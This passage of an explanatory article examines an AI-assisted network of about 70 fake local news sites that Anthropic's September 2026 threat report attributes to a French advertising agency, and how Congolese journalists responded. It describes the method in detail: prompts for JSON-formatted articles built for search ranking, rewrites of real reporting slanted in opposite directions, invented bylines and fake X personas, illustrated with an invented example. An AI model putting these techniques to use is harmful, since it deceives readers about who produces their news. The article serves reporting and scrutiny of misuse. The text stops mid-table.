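# Congolese journalists and the AI-written fake news network that Anthropic exposed in September 2026

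## Background: the war in eastern Congo, the Congolese media and the September 2026 report

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had misused its products. According to the report, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France, used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as local newspapers, and those sites carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The articles usually sided with the Congolese government, especially on regional mineral deals and its dispute with neighbouring Rwanda. About five weeks later, Jean Sovon reported for Global Voices, an online citizen-media project, that journalists in Congo had never known about the operation. Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA* (2026) carries the summary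 of Sovon's article.

Anthropic classes the case as an influence operation: a coordinated effort to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The concealment matters more here than whether any given sentence is true. A ministry that publishes slanted news under its own name is making propaganda in the open. An agency that publishes a perfectly accurate story under the name of a reporter who does not exist is running an influence operation, if the story is part of a plan to move opinion. The 70 websites were fabricated outlets, meaning sites that pose as independent newsrooms but have no real staff. Together with their linked accounts on X, formerly Twitter, they form the network, which Anthropic tracks under the label GTG-54002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's term for anyone it catches abusing AI.)

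### The war and the peace talks

The fighting covered in the articles takes place mainly in North Kivu and South Kivu, two provinces on Congo's eastern border. The Congolese army and its allied militias, the Wazalendo, are fighting the March 23 Movement, or M23, a rebel group named after a peace agreement of 23 March 2009 that its founders accused the government of breaking. M23 first rebelled in 2012 and lost the following year. It took up arms again in late 2021, and in early 2025 it captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of the two provinces. It now belongs to a political coalition, the Alliance Fleuve Congo, which is why negotiators write AFC/M23.

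Congo's government regards M23 as an arm of Rwanda. The United Nations has estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in Congo. When CNN asked Rwanda's president and commander-in-chief, Paul Kagame, about Rwandan troops there in February 2025, he answered "I don't know" (Hervada, 2025, *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit*). Rwanda's government, in turn, accuses Congo's of supporting the FDLR, an armed group that operates from Congolese territory and includes remnants of the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. Both governments care a good deal about whom foreign readers blame, because sanctions, mediation and investment depend partly on where the blame falls.

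Armed groups in eastern Congo fund themselves partly through the trade in the region's coltan, tin and gold. Congo also has copper and cobalt that foreign powers want, and Kinshasa has tied its diplomacy to them by pairing the agreements it made in Washington with a strategic partnership with the United States. An article on "regional mineral deals" that favours Kinshasa is therefore also about who gets to mine, and under whose protection.

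Two sets of negotiations have been under way since mid-2025, the first between Congo and Rwanda. The two countries signed a peace agreement under American mediation in mid-2025, and Presidents Félix Tshisekedi and Kagame formally endorsed it in Washington on 4 December 2025 (Radio France Internationale, *Un an après sa ratification, où en est l'accord de paix*, allAfrica, 2026). M23 was already advancing on the town of Uvira that day. It took Uvira on 10 December and withdrew a few days later.

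The second set, between Kinshasa and AFC/M23, is named after Doha, the capital of Qatar, which hosts it. Thirteen months after it began in July 2025, the parties had carried out less than a fifth of their commitments, according to the *Baromètre des accords de paix en Afrique*, a project that monitors peace agreements. Deutsche Welle reported the figure in allAfrica's *Les promesses déçues du processus de paix de Doha* (2026) and added that the number of displaced people kept rising. Delegates met again in Switzerland from 17 to 21 August 2026 and agreed on a roadmap for further talks. Qatar, the United States, Togo, Switzerland and the African Union Commission also signed the resulting statement, which allAfrica published as *Joint Statement Between DR Congo and the Alliance Fleuve Congo/March 23 Movement* (2026). The meeting did not end the fighting, as Radio France Internationale noted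 in allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree On Roadmap for Peace* (2026).

In late 2026, accounts of the situation depended heavily on who was speaking, even within the Congolese government, so coverage could easily be slanted without inventing facts. On the first anniversary of the Washington ceremony, a press release issued in Congo's name was headlined *U.S. and DR Congo Commemorate One Year of Washington Accords*: "commitments met and investment rising" (2026). The same day, Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, conceded to Deutsche Welle that results on the ground were still limited, and said that people around Uvira were still fleeing and returns were slow (allAfrica, *Accord de Washington*, 2026). Radio Okapi agreed with the minister, reporting that the parties had carried out only part of what they promised and that insecurity persisted in several areas (allAfrica,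 *Bilan mitigé des accords de Washington, un an après leur signature*, 2026).

According to Anthropic, the agency registered its web domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, just as both negotiations were starting. The timing suggests a possible link, but the network also addressed readers in the United States, Brazil and France, where the Kivus were not the main story, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

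### How Congolese people get their news

Congolese people get their news mostly from radio, which reaches further than any other medium. Only about a fifth of the country's more than 100 million people have electricity, and a battery-powered radio works where a television or router does not. Armed groups evidently consider radio important too. In 2026, militiamen threatened to burn down a station in the east, as the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in allAfrica's *In Eastern DR Congo, Journalists Face Death, Arson Threats* (2026). A new rebel movement also moved to vet the broadcasts of another station, Kamole FM, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *New DRC rebel coalition threatens radio station, to vet broadcasts* (2026).

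Language also favours radio. Almost all newspapers and news sites publish in French, the official language. Most people are more at home in one of the four national languages, Lingala, Swahili, Kikongo and Tshiluba, and much of radio is broadcast in these. A website in French would fail to reach a large part of the population even if everyone had an internet connection.

Estimates from the mid-2020s put internet users at somewhere between a quarter and a third of Congo's population, nearly all of them on phones. The percentage is imprecise because the number of users and the population are both estimates, and Congo last held a census in 1984. Facebook and WhatsApp are the everyday channels for people who are online, and a lot of news travels as voice notes, screenshots and forwarded text with no link to the site it came from. X has far fewer Congolese users, and they are disproportionately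 politicians, journalists, activists and people living abroad.

A network of websites and X accounts at first reaches only a small part of the Congolese audience. But that part includes the reporters and officials who spend their time on the web and X, and a story that one of them picks up can reach the radio by the evening.

Radio Okapi is probably the country's best-known newsroom. The UN peacekeeping mission and the Swiss foundation Hirondelle set it up in 2002, and it broadcasts in French and all four national languages. RTNC is the state broadcaster, Top Congo FM is a large private station in Kinshasa, and Actualité.cd, 7sur7.cd and mediacongo.net are among the main news sites. Foreign broadcasters, especially Radio France Internationale, have a big following. Congo Check, Balobaki Check and Eleza Fact specialise in fact-checking. They mostly check individual doubtful claims, photographs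 or videos, usually ones already circulating on Facebook or WhatsApp.

### An older information war

Congolese journalists already knew that people lie about this war. Campaigns for different sides were running well before the network linked to an advertising agency in France had its first domain.

The better-documented disinformation networks favour Rwanda. In 2024 Forbidden Stories, a consortium that continues the work of journalists who have been killed or threatened, published *Rwanda Classified* with partner newsrooms. Part of the investigation examined how networks spread disinformation on behalf of Kagame's government. When fighting escalated in early 2025, the consortium looked again, and Hervada found those networks still quite active. The war in North Kivu and the mineral trafficking that stems from it remained taboo subjects inside Rwanda.

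Rwanda's press makes the reverse accusation. Edwin Musoni of *The New Times*, a Kigali daily, made it in November 2026 in *How the FDLR-Kinshasa Propaganda Against Rwanda Is Financed, Coordinated and Exported* (allAfrica, 2026). His main source is Peter Kubwayo, a retired FDLR major who has returned to Rwanda and says the FDLR took him off the battlefield to gather material from the media. Kubwayo says money from Kinshasa paid for staff and technology to monitor what Rwandans said in the press, on blogs and on social media. The group then, he says, picked out remarks it could twist, removed traces of their origin and sent the result to Kinshasa. From there, by his account, the material spread through channels linked to the government's communications apparatus, including structures under its spokesman, Patrick Muyaya, and some of it reached Radio Okapi.

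This serious charge rests largely on the word of one man, Kubwayo, who changed sides in an armed conflict and told his story to the media after returning home to the country it favours. Musoni also cites the UN Group of Experts, which has found year after year that the Congolese government uses the FDLR as a proxy. Those findings lend some support to the military half of the story, but they do not show that Kinshasa paid for a propaganda desk, let alone that Radio Okapi ran its output.

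Some campaigns have little to do with either capital. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness studied posts about Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman whom the United States sanctioned in 2017 over what it called "opaque and corrupt mining and oil deals" in Congo. The US Treasury put Congo's losses from underpriced mining assets at more than $1.36 billion, according to openDemocracy's account of the findings. In July 2025 dozens of X accounts and at least ten Congolese news websites shared the misleading claim that an Israeli arbitration had cleared Gertler of all corruption allegations in Congo. A group of bot-like accounts then spread the reports and used them to argue against the sanctions, according to Global Witness's *Network of Bot-Like Accounts Supporting Sanctioned Mining Billionaire* (allAfrica, 2025). The accounts and sites also attacked Congolese civil society groups.

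The Gertler affair is the closest of these precedents to the French agency's network, because it also combined news sites with inauthentic-looking X accounts and centred on mining. But its misleading claim appeared on Congolese news websites, which local journalists can know and telephone, while the agency's outlets had no newsroom for an editor in Kinshasa to call.

Nothing public ties the network to any of these earlier campaigns. Anthropic saw signs that the Congo material might reflect the interests of one or more customers with a stake in the conflict, but it could not establish who they were and found no evidence that any government directed the work. Articles that favour Kinshasa could serve a private sponsor, such as a mining investor, as well as a government one.

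### What Anthropic published

The September document is the latest in a series of threat reports that Anthropic has published since 2025. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, whenever that activity began, so it includes the fake news network, which started publishing in 2025. The seven kinds of harm in the report are influence operations, hacking, spying on people, fraud, dangerous uses of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another without permission.

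The Congo articles belong to one of nine cases in the section on influence operations.

| Anthropic's label | Who ran it, in Anthropic's assessment | Main audience or target |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001 | A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, working for a Russian influence organisation | Central African Republic |
| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, an advertising agency in France | Six continents, with a focus on the US, Brazil, France and Congo |
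| GTG-84005 | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Voters in Malaysia |
| GTG-24015 | Four account holders supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's English-language audience |
| GTG-34001 | People working in or for three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreign audiences |
| GTG-54006 | One person in northern Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League |
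| GTG-84006 | People linked to the Iranian exile opposition group MEK | Iranians at home and abroad |
| GTG-54004 | One unidentified person, apparently in Kenya | Kenyans on X |
| GTG-84002 | One operator, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The Muslim Brotherhood, the war in Sudan and UN human rights bodies |

Unlike most of the nine cases, the French network had no evident political master or cause. It wrote for different political camps in different countries. Anthropic considers this characteristic of influence-as-a-service, in which a private company runs influence operations for paying clients. The Malaysian case is also commercial.

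Almost everything known about the network comes from Anthropic, whose product the agency used. The company has an obvious interest in looking vigilant, but it also has evidence that nobody else could have, because it can see what a customer asks Claude to write before it appears online. Anthropic says that it can't see what happens after an article is published, and that it then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. Its account therefore deserves more trust on who produced the articles, and how, than on what happened to them in Congo.

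Most of the first news coverage focused on other cases. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) and, in French, La Télé's *Anthropic dit avoir stoppé des opérations de surveillance avec Claude* (2026) both led with surveillance. Radio France Internationale highlighted the African cases within days. Its summary included the 318 articles, the 70 sites, the name of the agency and the fact that the clients were unknown. The Senegalese site PressAfrik republished the summary in French in September as *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*.

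Global Voices is an international network of writers and translators, many of them volunteers. It grew out of a project at Harvard in the mid-2000s and covers places that larger newsrooms tend to visit only in a crisis. In its article of 19 October, Sovon took Anthropic's figures as given and turned to journalists in the country that the 318 articles were about.

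## How the network wrote and published its articles

Based on the figures Sovon took from Anthropic, a handful of people could have run the operation, since software did nearly all of the writing. Anthropic removed a single Claude account, which had supplied about 70 fake outlets, each with an X account in its own name. More than 250 other X accounts, used for commenting, posed as ordinary people and spread the outlets' articles.

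### Setting up the outlets

The operators registered the outlets' domain names from France, about one a day. They ran all the sites on shared hosting, behind what Anthropic calls a single deployment. A deployment is a copy of a program running on a server, and one copy can serve many websites. In a common arrangement, the reader's browser sends the site's domain name to the program, which uses it to pick the right title, logo and articles. Readers in São Paulo and Kinshasa would then see local papers that seemed unrelated, even though the same program produced both. Adding another paper to such a system takes little more than a new name and logo.

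It is cheap, but it also left a common identifier behind all the sites, which Anthropic's investigators used to connect them.

The operators signed the articles with the names of journalists who, Anthropic found, did not exist. A byline on a small news site implies that someone asked questions, that an editor read the result, and that there is a person to complain to if the article is wrong.

Most of the commenting accounts on X date from the same period, June and July 2025, and many used AI-generated profile photographs. Each outlet had between three and four of them on average. That is a small number for this kind of operation (the Malaysian one in the same report had about a thousand accounts), but it is enough to keep a new article from looking completely ignored.

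Another network of fake news sites appeared in the same months, and readers of the French press might confuse the two. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 139 fake French-language news sites created between February and August 2025. It attributed them to Storm-1516, a disinformation operation with ties to the Kremlin, and said they were used to distribute particular hoaxes. Anthropic draws no connection between those sites and the agency's, and it describes a different method, since much of the agency's material began as somebody else's genuine reporting.

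### From prompt to published page

The operators used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real articles by working journalists with the slant the operators wanted for each country. The prompts for both tasks specified the same fixed output format, which suited a program better than a human editor.

The agency's prompts asked Claude for articles in JSON, a plain-text format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field, so that a program could extract the headline, summary and body automatically. The text already included HTML tags, which tell a browser what is a heading, a paragraph or a link. The prompts also set exact character limits, presumably so that the articles would fit the page template. The system could therefore publish Claude's articles without anyone reading, trimming or formatting them first.

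Each article also had to contain three or four internal links, which usually means links to other pages of the same site. Search engines follow links to find pages and judge their importance. Anthropic concluded that the operators designed the articles to build authority, the marketing term for the standing a site gains in this way. Marketing agencies routinely do the same for ordinary businesses. Here it might have helped an unknown newspaper appear in searches for news of a mining agreement.

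None of these instructions looks sinister on its own. Anthropic reports that Claude refused requests in several other cases, including a request from the operator in Bangui, who wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. It mentions no refusals in the French case, which is not very surprising, since many legitimate publishers ask language models to shorten, translate and reformat articles, and a request to retell a story for conservative readers could come from a media studies teacher. The deception lay mostly outside the text, in the invented author and newsroom.

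Anthropic counted at least 8,913 published articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. A writer who completed three rewrites every working day would need about thirteen years to produce as many. If the sites began publishing in July 2025 and stopped at some point between December 2025 and August 2026, the period in which Anthropic disrupted the operations it describes, the whole network put out between 20 and 60 articles a day, or less than one per site. A visitor to a single outlet would have seen a local news page with few new articles, and could have recognized the scale of the operation only by knowing that the 70 sites were connected.

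Some of the coverage misdescribed this output. *Anthropic revela el uso de Claude en espionaje y fabricación de armas* (Rojas, 2026), published in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, reported that the agency had produced at least 8,913 false articles, but Anthropic doesn't claim that. It says that some of the articles were original and others were slanted versions of real reporting, without giving the proportions, and a slanted version can keep every fact of the original story. The outlets and their reporters were fake, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the articles contained false statements.

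### Three kinds of manipulation

According to Anthropic, the operators repeatedly used three tactics. They rewrote the same source story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences, added a political angle to stories that had none, and moved stories across borders to unrelated regions, removing the context.

An invented example, not taken from the network's sites, shows how these work. Suppose the website of a radio station in Maniema, a tin-mining province west of the Kivus, publishes a story that has nothing to do with politics. It reports that the road authority will close a bridge for three weeks because an engineer has found rust in its supports. Lorries carrying ore will have to take a longer route, and the authority apologises to drivers.

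The operators begin by giving Claude the article and telling it to rewrite it for a Congolese news site that favours the government. The new version keeps the bridge, the rust and the three weeks, but it opens with the war next door, claiming that Rwandan aggression has drained money meant for roads and that the tin trade is now suffering as a result. The engineer did not say this, but it is a plausible claim about a road in eastern Congo, so a reader who knows the region might accept it.

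The network then uses the same source to support two opposite arguments. On a site for conservative Americans, it presents the rusty bridge as a reason to support Washington's minerals partnership with Kinshasa, claiming that American companies would build bridges that last. On a site for left-wing readers in France, it presents the bridge as a reason to oppose the partnership, claiming that foreign mining companies wear out the roads and leave villagers to pay for the repairs. Both versions quote the same engineer. Hardly anyone will see both, because they appear in different languages on sites that seem unrelated.

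Finally, a site posing as a local paper in the interior of Brazil runs the story under a headline about an unsafe bridge on an ore route. It leaves out Maniema and the date the bridge will reopen. The article now reads like a warning about mining in Brazil, and a reader could not tell from the page that it started as a traffic notice in Congo.

A fact-checker who called the road authority would confirm that the bridge is closed and rusty. The false part is the impression that four independent newsrooms covered the same event and wrote those four stories. None of the text states this outright, but readers assume it because the sites look like newspapers.

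Real reporting is useful to an operation like this because it is topical, detailed and free. Like the French agency, the Malaysian operation made use of it. Its operators scraped genuine Malaysian journalism for a site called Malaysia Pulse and had the model rewrite it several times before publishing it under invented bylines. They also took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the attribution so that the articles looked like independent Malaysian reporting.

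### Congo's share of a worldwide network

Of the 8,913 articles, 318 (about 3.6 per cent) were about Congo, an average of between four and five per site.

News coverage has tended to focus on the readers' own country and so understate the network's scale. The account that PressAfrik republished gives the 318 articles and the 70 sites in one sentence without a worldwide total, so a reader could easily conclude that all 70 sites were built to publish 318 articles about Congo. In Brazil, Batista (2026) asked in the headline, *Manipulação política antes das eleições?*, whether this was political manipulation before the country's elections, and described a network aimed at Brazilians. But Batista also listed the United States, France and Congo as targets and gave the worldwide total of 8,913, which shows that the network was not built to target any single country.

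Anthropic nevertheless describes a heavy focus on Congo, which seems at odds with the 3.6 per cent figure. It has published no matching counts for the United States, Brazil or France, so outsiders can't rank the four countries. The description is still believable, because newspapers outside Africa write little about Congo, and four or five articles each is a lot for outlets that supposedly cover local news on six continents. The activity on X also focused on Congo more than the articles did. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the outlets' accounts had some tie to the country. Congo seems to have been an early priority for a worldwide network.

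Anthropic says the 318 articles "typically" supported the Congolese government, so some may have taken another line. It does not say how many, which would be useful to know because the network argued opposite sides to different readers. Anthropic says little else about the articles' content, and its written account quotes none of them. It also does not explain how it counted them, for instance whether an article that mentions Congo in passing would qualify.

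In 2025 the Congolese government blamed Rwanda for M23, said that Congolese minerals were leaving the country illegally through Rwanda, and argued that a partnership with the United States would bring investment and some protection. Many Congolese agree with all of this, and UN investigators have documented many of the charges against Rwanda. An article could therefore have followed the government's line closely and still been well founded.

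At least some of these articles were for foreign readers. They appeared across the network's sites as well as on the page devoted to Congo. In September 2025, several sites published nearly identical pieces about Congo and Rwanda. The operators had changed the tone of each for a different regional audience, which would have been unnecessary if the pieces were meant only for Congolese readers. Even attentive Congolese journalists could have missed this part of the output if they followed only Congolese media.

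Anthropic has released a representative sample of the outlets, with their domain names and X accounts, and makes the full list available separately. Other researchers can use the domain names to look for surviving pages, or search web archives if the sites are gone. An independent reading of even 50 of the 318 articles would be a substantial test of Anthropic's summary. It would show what language the articles were in, how consistently they backed the government, and whether any drew on the work of Congolese reporters.

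### LKM Company and the unknown clients

Anthropic says it traced the network to LKM Company but explains little about how. The domains were registered from France, and the sites shared one deployment. Anthropic also banned an organisation along with the account, which suggests that the customer had signed up as a business. Software companies usually hold a name, an email address and payment details for their business customers. If Anthropic relied on such records, the attribution is probably sound, although customers can give false details. Anthropic hasn't said what it relied on or how confident it is in the finding, whereas it claims high confidence that material in its Russian state-media cases reached the outlets concerned.

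Anthropic also cites no outside confirmation of its findings about LKM Company. In the Bangui case, INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project tipped Anthropic off and independently confirmed who the people were. Batista rightly warned Brazilian readers that both the numbers and the attribution come from Anthropic's own investigation. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), on the Chinese-language site anoni.net, researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, cautioned in October that the September report covers only what one company could see and detect over a short period, and that some of its attributions carry limited confidence. They were writing about the surveillance cases, but their first point applies equally to LKM Company.

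Searches for LKM Company's name turn up no reply to Anthropic, though the company may have answered on its own website or in private. Anthropic has made a specific accusation against the firm and had unusually good access, but it has so far not shown all of its evidence.

Anthropic writes that the network shifted its political stances to suit "whoever was paying at the time", but Anthropic could not identify the customers behind the Congolese content. It therefore appears to have inferred the payments from the shifting stances, which paying customers would explain well.

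A commercial motive is also plausible. The operators wrote for search engines, and an advertising agency can earn money by selling advertising space or links on sites that rank well. Partisan news attracts clicks whichever party it favors, so the political content may have been a way to draw traffic. The commenting accounts don't rule this out, since ordinary spammers also use fake accounts. But the Congolese articles fit this explanation poorly. Someone who only wanted traffic would be unlikely to choose central African mineral diplomacy as a subject, so somebody probably wanted those articles published for their content. The agency may also have done both, using cheaply produced articles to build up the sites' standing and then selling space on them to political customers.

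Anthropic had firmer evidence of a commercial operation in the Malaysian case than in that of LKM Company. It had the Malaysian operators' own documentation, which advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It also saw them pursue a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though it found no sign that they got one, and saw a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic reports no sales material or negotiations with a buyer for LKM Company.

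Even a signed contract might not show whether a client knew that the outlets were fake. *Glass Onion*, a study by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, examined websites that imitated real English- and Chinese-language news outlets. It linked material on the sites to 30 Chinese companies and three individuals in public relations and digital marketing, and found evidence that they had used the sites in contracts to promote the activities of bodies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The likely clients often shared the articles on Chinese platforms as proof that influential media had covered them, but Graphika could not tell whether they knew that the outlets were imitations. A mining company or ministry that paid a French agency for international press coverage could also have believed that the newspapers were real.

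An X account that presented itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's accounts. This is very weak evidence that Kinshasa was involved, since anyone can follow an account and a patriotic user might well follow an outlet that took Congo's side. Anthropic found no government involvement, but that is also weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic could examine the prompts and trace the web infrastructure, but it could not see the agency's bank account, and a government that bought coverage through an intermediary need not have left any trace in the prompts or on the servers.

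The articles don't indicate who might have paid for them either. By contrast, the posts in the campaign for Dan Gertler that Global Witness described on allAfrica mentioned him by name.

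## What Congolese journalists and fact-checkers said

Global Voices published Sovon's article in French on 19 October 2026, 39 days after the disclosure. Its headline translates as "Anthropic revealed an AI operation that journalists in the DRC had never known about". Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA dont les journalistes de la RDC* carries the headline above a one-sentence summary, which lists the articles' subjects as the war in the east, relations with Rwanda and disputed mineral resources. The headline and summary name no journalist or newsroom and do not give a number of interviews. They support only one statement about Congolese journalists, that they did not know about the operation.

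Sovon edits Global Voices' coverage of French-speaking sub-Saharan Africa. According to his Global Voices author page, *Jean Sovon*, he trained as a sociologist, specialises in human rights and previously worked for online media in Togo and elsewhere in West Africa. In an April 2026 article in Global Voices' *AI in the Global Majority*, he asked why fewer than 12 per cent of Africans really had access to AI.

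Sovon probably wrote the October article in French, since Global Voices credits its translators by name and Tolerance.ca credits only him. But he may have written it in English first and translated it himself.

### How much the headline proves

The headline is about an operation, and a journalist could have read the network's articles without knowing that there was one. Congolese news websites shared the misleading claim from the campaign for Dan Gertler, according to allAfrica (2025), so people at those sites had seen it. But they may not have known that a group of bot-like accounts was spreading their reports. Similarly, a reporter in Kinshasa might have seen one of the French agency's articles on X and taken it for the work of a small foreign paper. That reporter could truthfully tell Sovon that they hadn't known about the operation.

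It is hard to tell from the headline whether the network failed or succeeded. Congolese journalists could have been unaware of the operation either because nobody in Congo opened its sites or because thousands of people read them and took them for real newsrooms. Only evidence about the sites' audience can show which happened.

The number of interviews matters too. The French headline refers to "les journalistes de la RDC", which reads like a statement about the whole profession, but a reporter can interview only some of its members. Suppose Sovon picked journalists at random and none of them had known. If a share *p* of all Congolese journalists did know, the chance of getting *n* such answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five interviews, *p* could be as high as 45 per cent and this result would still occur one time in twenty. The corresponding share is about 26 per cent with ten interviews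 and almost 10 per cent with thirty.

Real interviews are less informative than that, because reporters find people through their contacts. Someone who calls five editors in Kinshasa learns little about radio journalists in Bunia or Kalemie. Journalists who know each other tend to read the same things, so the fifth "no" adds less information than the first.

Memory is another difficulty. Several of the network's sites ran their nearly identical pieces about Congo and Rwanda in September 2025, thirteen months before Sovon's article appeared. Few people can say whether they saw a particular web page a year ago, especially if its title was designed to sound like any local newspaper's. A better test would be to show journalists a list of the agency's outlets mixed with invented names. If they recognised the invented names as often as the agency's, their answers would not be evidence that they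 had seen the sites. Newsrooms could also search their archives and group chats for links to the sites, which does not depend on memory.

The answers still have some value. Journalists spend more time than most Congolese people on the web and on X, where the network operated, and those who cover the east have a professional reason to notice new outlets writing about it. If they had never come across any of the 318 articles on their own subject, the network probably had little presence in Congolese newsrooms. That finding is plausible, though narrower than the headline suggests. It also applies only to Congo, and at least some of the articles were for readers abroad, whose reading habits a journalist in Goma cannot observe.

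### How the news spread

The first reports gave Congolese readers little reason to think that the story concerned them. La Télé, a regional broadcaster in Switzerland, published an article at 5.15 on the morning after the disclosure. It covered the surveillance cases, then weapons, dating scams and the accusation that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly used Claude. Later that day, Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, highlighted a consultant in Bamako who had used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a system that could monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards.

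The editors' choice was reasonable, because a state that can track nearly every phone in the country is a more obvious danger than an advertising agency with many websites. But someone who read only the top of these stories would have learned about Mali and not about Congo.

Radio France Internationale's account, which PressAfrik republished, put the African cases first and named Congo at the start. *L'IA Claude d'Anthropic détournée pour des opérations d'influence dans cinq pays africains* (Bella, 2026), published by the news site Africa Presse on 13 September, did the same. It listed Congo first among the five countries and called the report damning. Both articles describe the subject as malicious uses of the company's "propre agent" ("own agent"). This unusual description of Claude suggests that one article drew on the other or that both drew on a third text. The two articles are therefore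 weak evidence that two newsrooms investigated the case separately.

PressAfrik did more of its own work on Mali, which borders Senegal. It ran the French broadcaster's text for the continent as a whole, but a separate article, *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude* (Traoré, 2026), covered the SIM cards. An outlet in Brazzaville or Kinshasa might have given the Congolese case similar treatment.

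One writer in Brazil, Batista, gave the network a local angle. Batista's article, published on 28 September by the technology site BIT magazine, framed the story around the first round of Brazil's general election, six days later. The article was about the network itself, while much of the early coverage elsewhere treated it as one item in a long list of abuses.

The outlets also differed in how far they vouched for the findings. La Télé's headline attributed to Anthropic the claim that it had stopped the operations, and Batista used similar wording. Traoré put the central claim about Mali in the French conditional, "utiliseraient", which journalists use for things they have not confirmed themselves. Global Voices wrote "a révélé" ("revealed"), which treats the operation as established. Outsiders can check that the sites exist, so the stronger verb is defensible for that part of the story.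 It is harder to defend for the identity of the agency, because Anthropic has published much less evidence about it.

All this coverage comes from one document, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), so repetition in Senegal, Brazil and Switzerland does not make its figures more certain. Sovon's headline, however, is about whether journalists in Congo had known, which the company could not have learned from its own records.

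Anthropic wrote that it hoped the report would give governments and civil society a clearer view of emerging threats. People in Congo were more likely to get the news from Radio France Internationale than from a long English document on an American company's website, and some journalists there had probably heard of the network well before Sovon's article appeared. This is consistent with the headline, in which "had never known" refers to the time before the disclosure.

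### Congolese newsrooms and fact-checkers

General searches on the case return coverage from Swiss, Canadian, Senegalese and Brazilian outlets, but none from Congolese ones. Congolese media may still have covered it, since radio broadcasts and WhatsApp discussions often leave no trace on the web, and a short item on a Kinshasa news site can easily rank below dozens of foreign articles. Finding out whether Radio Okapi, Actualité.cd, 7sur7.cd, Congo Check or Balobaki Check covered the disclosure would require checking their archives and broadcast schedules.

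Congolese fact-checkers had spoken about disinformation in the east before anyone outside the agency and its clients is known to have been aware of the network. One of them is Nadine Kampire, a journalist and lawyer who co-founded Afia Amani Grands-Lacs, a media network that checks facts across the Great Lakes region. After M23 captured Goma, she gave an interview to Media Defence, a London-based organisation that provides legal help to journalists, which published it under a quotation from her, *Good information saves lives*.

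When an armed group is about to enter a city, a family deciding whether to leave needs to know which road is open and where the shooting is, and a false message about either can kill people. An article arguing that Kinshasa deserves American investment does harm more slowly, if it does any. A fact-checker with time for only one item that day would be right to check the message about the road.

Congolese fact-checkers could have missed the network without being careless. Many of its articles may have contained nothing false to correct, and a slanted commentary on a mineral deal would rarely seem urgent next to a rumour about an attack.

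### The authorities, the press unions and Rwanda

The official response is unclear for much the same reason as the Congolese coverage. A comment from Kinshasa would most likely come from Patrick Muyaya, the communications minister and government spokesman, at a briefing or on the state broadcaster, and would reach foreign websites only if a news agency reported it. The government had little to gain by raising the matter, because the articles usually took its side and a statement would invite questions about who had paid for them. But it could easily have denied involvement, since Anthropic had not implicated any government.

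Congo's media regulator, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel et de la communication, is known mostly for acting against coverage the government dislikes. In June 2025, around the time the advertising agency in France was registering its domains, the regulator banned the media from covering former president Joseph Kabila for 90 days. Kabila had recently appeared in Goma, which M23 controlled. The regulator can pressure a Congolese station by threatening to suspend it, but that threat would not work on the advertising agency, whose newspapers had no Congolese staff, studio or licence to lose.

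Other officials had gone further that year. In January 2025, Constant Mutamba, then justice minister, threatened the death penalty for anyone, including journalists, who relayed the activities of M23 and the Rwandan army. Such threats could affect what a journalist in Kinshasa would tell a reporter about a network that favoured the government. It is safe to say "I had never heard of it" but not to speculate about the client. Journalists in Goma and Bukavu face the opposite danger, because the rebels whom the articles opposed are in charge there. This doesn't mean that anyone misled Sovon. But fear is more likely to have kept people from discussing who was behind the network than from admitting that they had seen it.

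The press unions have a more direct interest in the case than the regulator does, because the Union nationale de la presse du Congo issues the country's press cards and invented reporters undermine their value. A union could also confirm whether a byline belonged to a member. This would help only with outlets that claimed to employ Congolese journalists, and the network's bylines were spread across six continents.

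Rwanda had the clearest motive to publicise the disclosure, since the articles typically supported its opponent. Yet when Musoni accused Kinshasa in *The New Times* of organising propaganda, two months after the disclosure, his main source was still Kubwayo, the former FDLR officer. The network would have fitted his argument poorly anyway, because nobody had linked it to the FDLR.

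## How many real readers the sites reached

Nobody has published a count of the network's readers. Anthropic reports that most of the articles it found drew little observable engagement from real people, and that it disrupted the operation early, before the sites could build an audience. This is probably true for Congo, although much of the support for it is a lack of evidence to the contrary.

The sites had several months to find readers and published nearly nine thousand articles, so "early" is a generous description. If hardly anyone read them, this may be mainly because it is hard to get people to read an unknown newspaper.

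### The Breakout Scale

Researchers who expose an influence operation seldom know what its operators wanted, let alone whether it changed any reader's mind. *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Ben Nimmo, proposed measuring how far the material travels, which is easier. Nimmo, who led investigations at Graphika, wanted researchers to be able to compare operations as they found them, using evidence that anyone could check. The scale is therefore based on which platforms carry the material, which communities it reaches and who repeats it. A community is a group of people who mostly follow and talk to one another, such as a political party's supporters.

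The examples in the right-hand column are invented. They show what would have put one of the network's Congo articles in each category.

| Category | Nimmo's definition | Invented example |
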